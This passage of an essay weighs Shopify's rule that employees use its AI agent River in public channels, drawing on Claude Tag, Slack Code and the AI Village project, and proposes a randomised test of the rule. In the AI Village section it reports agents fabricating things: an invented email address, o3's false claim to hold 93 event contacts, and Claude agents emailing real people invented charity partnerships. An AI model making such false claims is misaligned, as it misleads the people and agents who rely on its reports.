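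Others can still see how much people use the private tools. Bessemer Venture Partners reports that Shopify tracks AI use by team and project, and First Round describes an internal leaderboard of who spends the most on Cursor. An employee can ask a naive question without colleagues seeing it, but colleagues may still see that the employee asks a lot of questions.

Displacement also makes River's archive less useful for learning. If people take their most basic questions elsewhere, the old threads will mainly contain questions they were comfortable asking in public. New employees, who would benefit most from seeing others struggle, may read those threads, conclude that everyone else already knows the basics, and become even more reluctant to ask.

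### Other agents in company chat

Other workplace agents encourage people to work where others can watch but don't require it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes an agent that anyone in a Slack channel can give a task. Anthropic's Cat Wu told Fortune (2026) that the company's earlier products were "very single player", but that everyone in a channel can see what Claude Tag is doing and redirect it.

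Claude Tag also accepts direct messages, which Anthropic recommends for personal tasks. A company can turn these off, but that would not reproduce Shopify's rule, because employees could still use Claude Tag in private channels. In its help pages, Anthropic recommends a private channel for sensitive connections.

Other teams can learn less from work done in private channels. Anthropic says Claude Tag can save general notes from a public channel for use throughout the workspace, but keeps notes from a private channel in that channel. If a team working in a private channel finds a fix for a common fault, Claude Tag will not share it with other teams through its notes.

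People who regret a request to Claude Tag can delete the message in Slack, but Anthropic keeps the text in its transcript of the session. If they edit the message, the transcript contains both versions.

Slack's owner, Salesforce, launched a similar product, Slack Code, in August 2026. According to *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (Nuñez, 2026), it opens a channel for each project, where colleagues can follow an agent's plan and code changes. When the work is done, the agent archives the channel as a searchable record. Slack's managers argue that this visibility protects companies from bad software made by inexperienced users, though they have a commercial interest in moving AI work into Slack. The same release also improved direct messages with agents, so employees can still work with agents without colleagues watching.

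Open channels may also prompt requests that nobody would otherwise make. Jeff Wang of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, told Nuñez that the company's sales staff report many of its bugs in Slack, where a technical colleague can pass them to the agent. A salesperson who would never open a coding tool can mention a bug in a channel. Counting only the questions people avoid asking in public would miss this benefit.

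### AI Village and its online audience

Anyone online can watch the agents in AI Village, a project that the charity AI Digest has run since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer, and together they pursue goals such as raising money for charity or organising an event. Viewers can follow their screens, their group chat and summaries of their reasoning. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that viewers could also write to the agents in the chat during the first months.

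Some viewers helped, including one who had to point out that an agent had invented the email address it was trying to write to. Others had requests of their own, such as travel plans for Warsaw, maths tutoring in Spanish, computer games and a page on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography (Tekofsky, *Season 1 Recap*). The organisers had to introduce moderation earlier than planned. According to an AI-written history on AI Digest's website, pranksters also fooled the agents with stories about surging "squirrel stocks".

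Adam Binksmith, the founder of AI Digest, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village* that there was plenty of mischief, but that the people who stayed and wrote most of the messages were often helpful. The audience did not prevent the mischief, probably because the viewers were strangers with little to lose, and the other viewers may have enjoyed the joke. Shopify employees, by contrast, write to River under their own names in front of coworkers.

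The organisers closed the chat to viewers in the summer of 2025, although people could still watch. Early agents had needed human help to make progress, but newer ones could manage alone, and the organisers wanted to be confident that the agents were coming up with their own strategies. Binksmith gives this, rather than misuse, as the reason for the change.

The AI Village project provides some evidence that working in the open can spread good methods. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes a contest in which agents tried to complete as many online games as possible. Agents announced in a shared chat which games they were beating, and others copied them and scored higher than they would have alone. When the organisers repeated the contest without a shared chat, agents stuck with the first game they found.

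Mistakes spread in the same way. While viewers could still write in the chat, OpenAI's o3 model falsely claimed to have a list of 93 contacts for an event. The other agents believed the claim, which wasted more than eight hours. A misleading River thread could similarly become the starting point for the next employee's work.

The audience did not reliably catch mistakes either. Later in 2025, after the chat had closed, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities. Dozens of the emails reached real people. Binksmith acknowledges that the agents produce far more than the team can read. Shopify has the same problem with about 60,000 River sessions a month, although its staff do review River's code. A public record helps people find out afterwards what went wrong, but it prevents a mistake only if someone reads it in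 time.

Viewers may care about taking part as well as watching. With viewers in the chat, the agents raised $1,984 for charity. In 2026, more capable agents repeated the fundraiser in a chat closed to viewers and raised $510. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes the drop mainly to lower viewer interest, partly because viewers could no longer join in. But the novelty had also worn off, and the new agents advertised mostly to other AI agents, so the effect of closing the chat is unknown.

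### How Shopify could test its rule

Working in the open could help colleagues learn from each other, correct mistakes early and see who asked for what. It could also lead people to give up questions and experiments, or take them elsewhere, because others would see them. In Bernstein's study, curtains hid factory crews from their managers but not from each other, and output rose. Shopify could similarly limit a channel to an employee's own team, which might preserve much of the learning without making a beginner ask questions in front of the chief executive.

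Shopify could randomly assign teams to one of three arrangements for a few months. Some would keep the present rule, some could also use River in team-only channels, and some could also send it direct messages. Four comparisons would help to decide between the arguments:

- Basic questions: comparing how many each group asked across River and all the other tools would show whether the present rule deters such questions or only moves them.
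- Corrections: researchers could count how often a colleague's comment changes what River does, and how much of each group's code needs repair later. Random assignment matters here, because colleagues probably join the hardest threads, which could make their help look harmful.
- The spread of methods: if a useful way of searching the logs reached other teams just as quickly when people could work privately, Lütke's main argument would be much weaker.
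- New employees: the time they take to complete ordinary tasks without help would show whether watching others makes up for any questions they are afraid to ask.

If employees learned that researchers or managers were reading their chats in the private tools to count basic questions, they might stop asking them there too. Software could sort the questions and report only totals for each group of teams, and Shopify would have to tell staff this before the test began.
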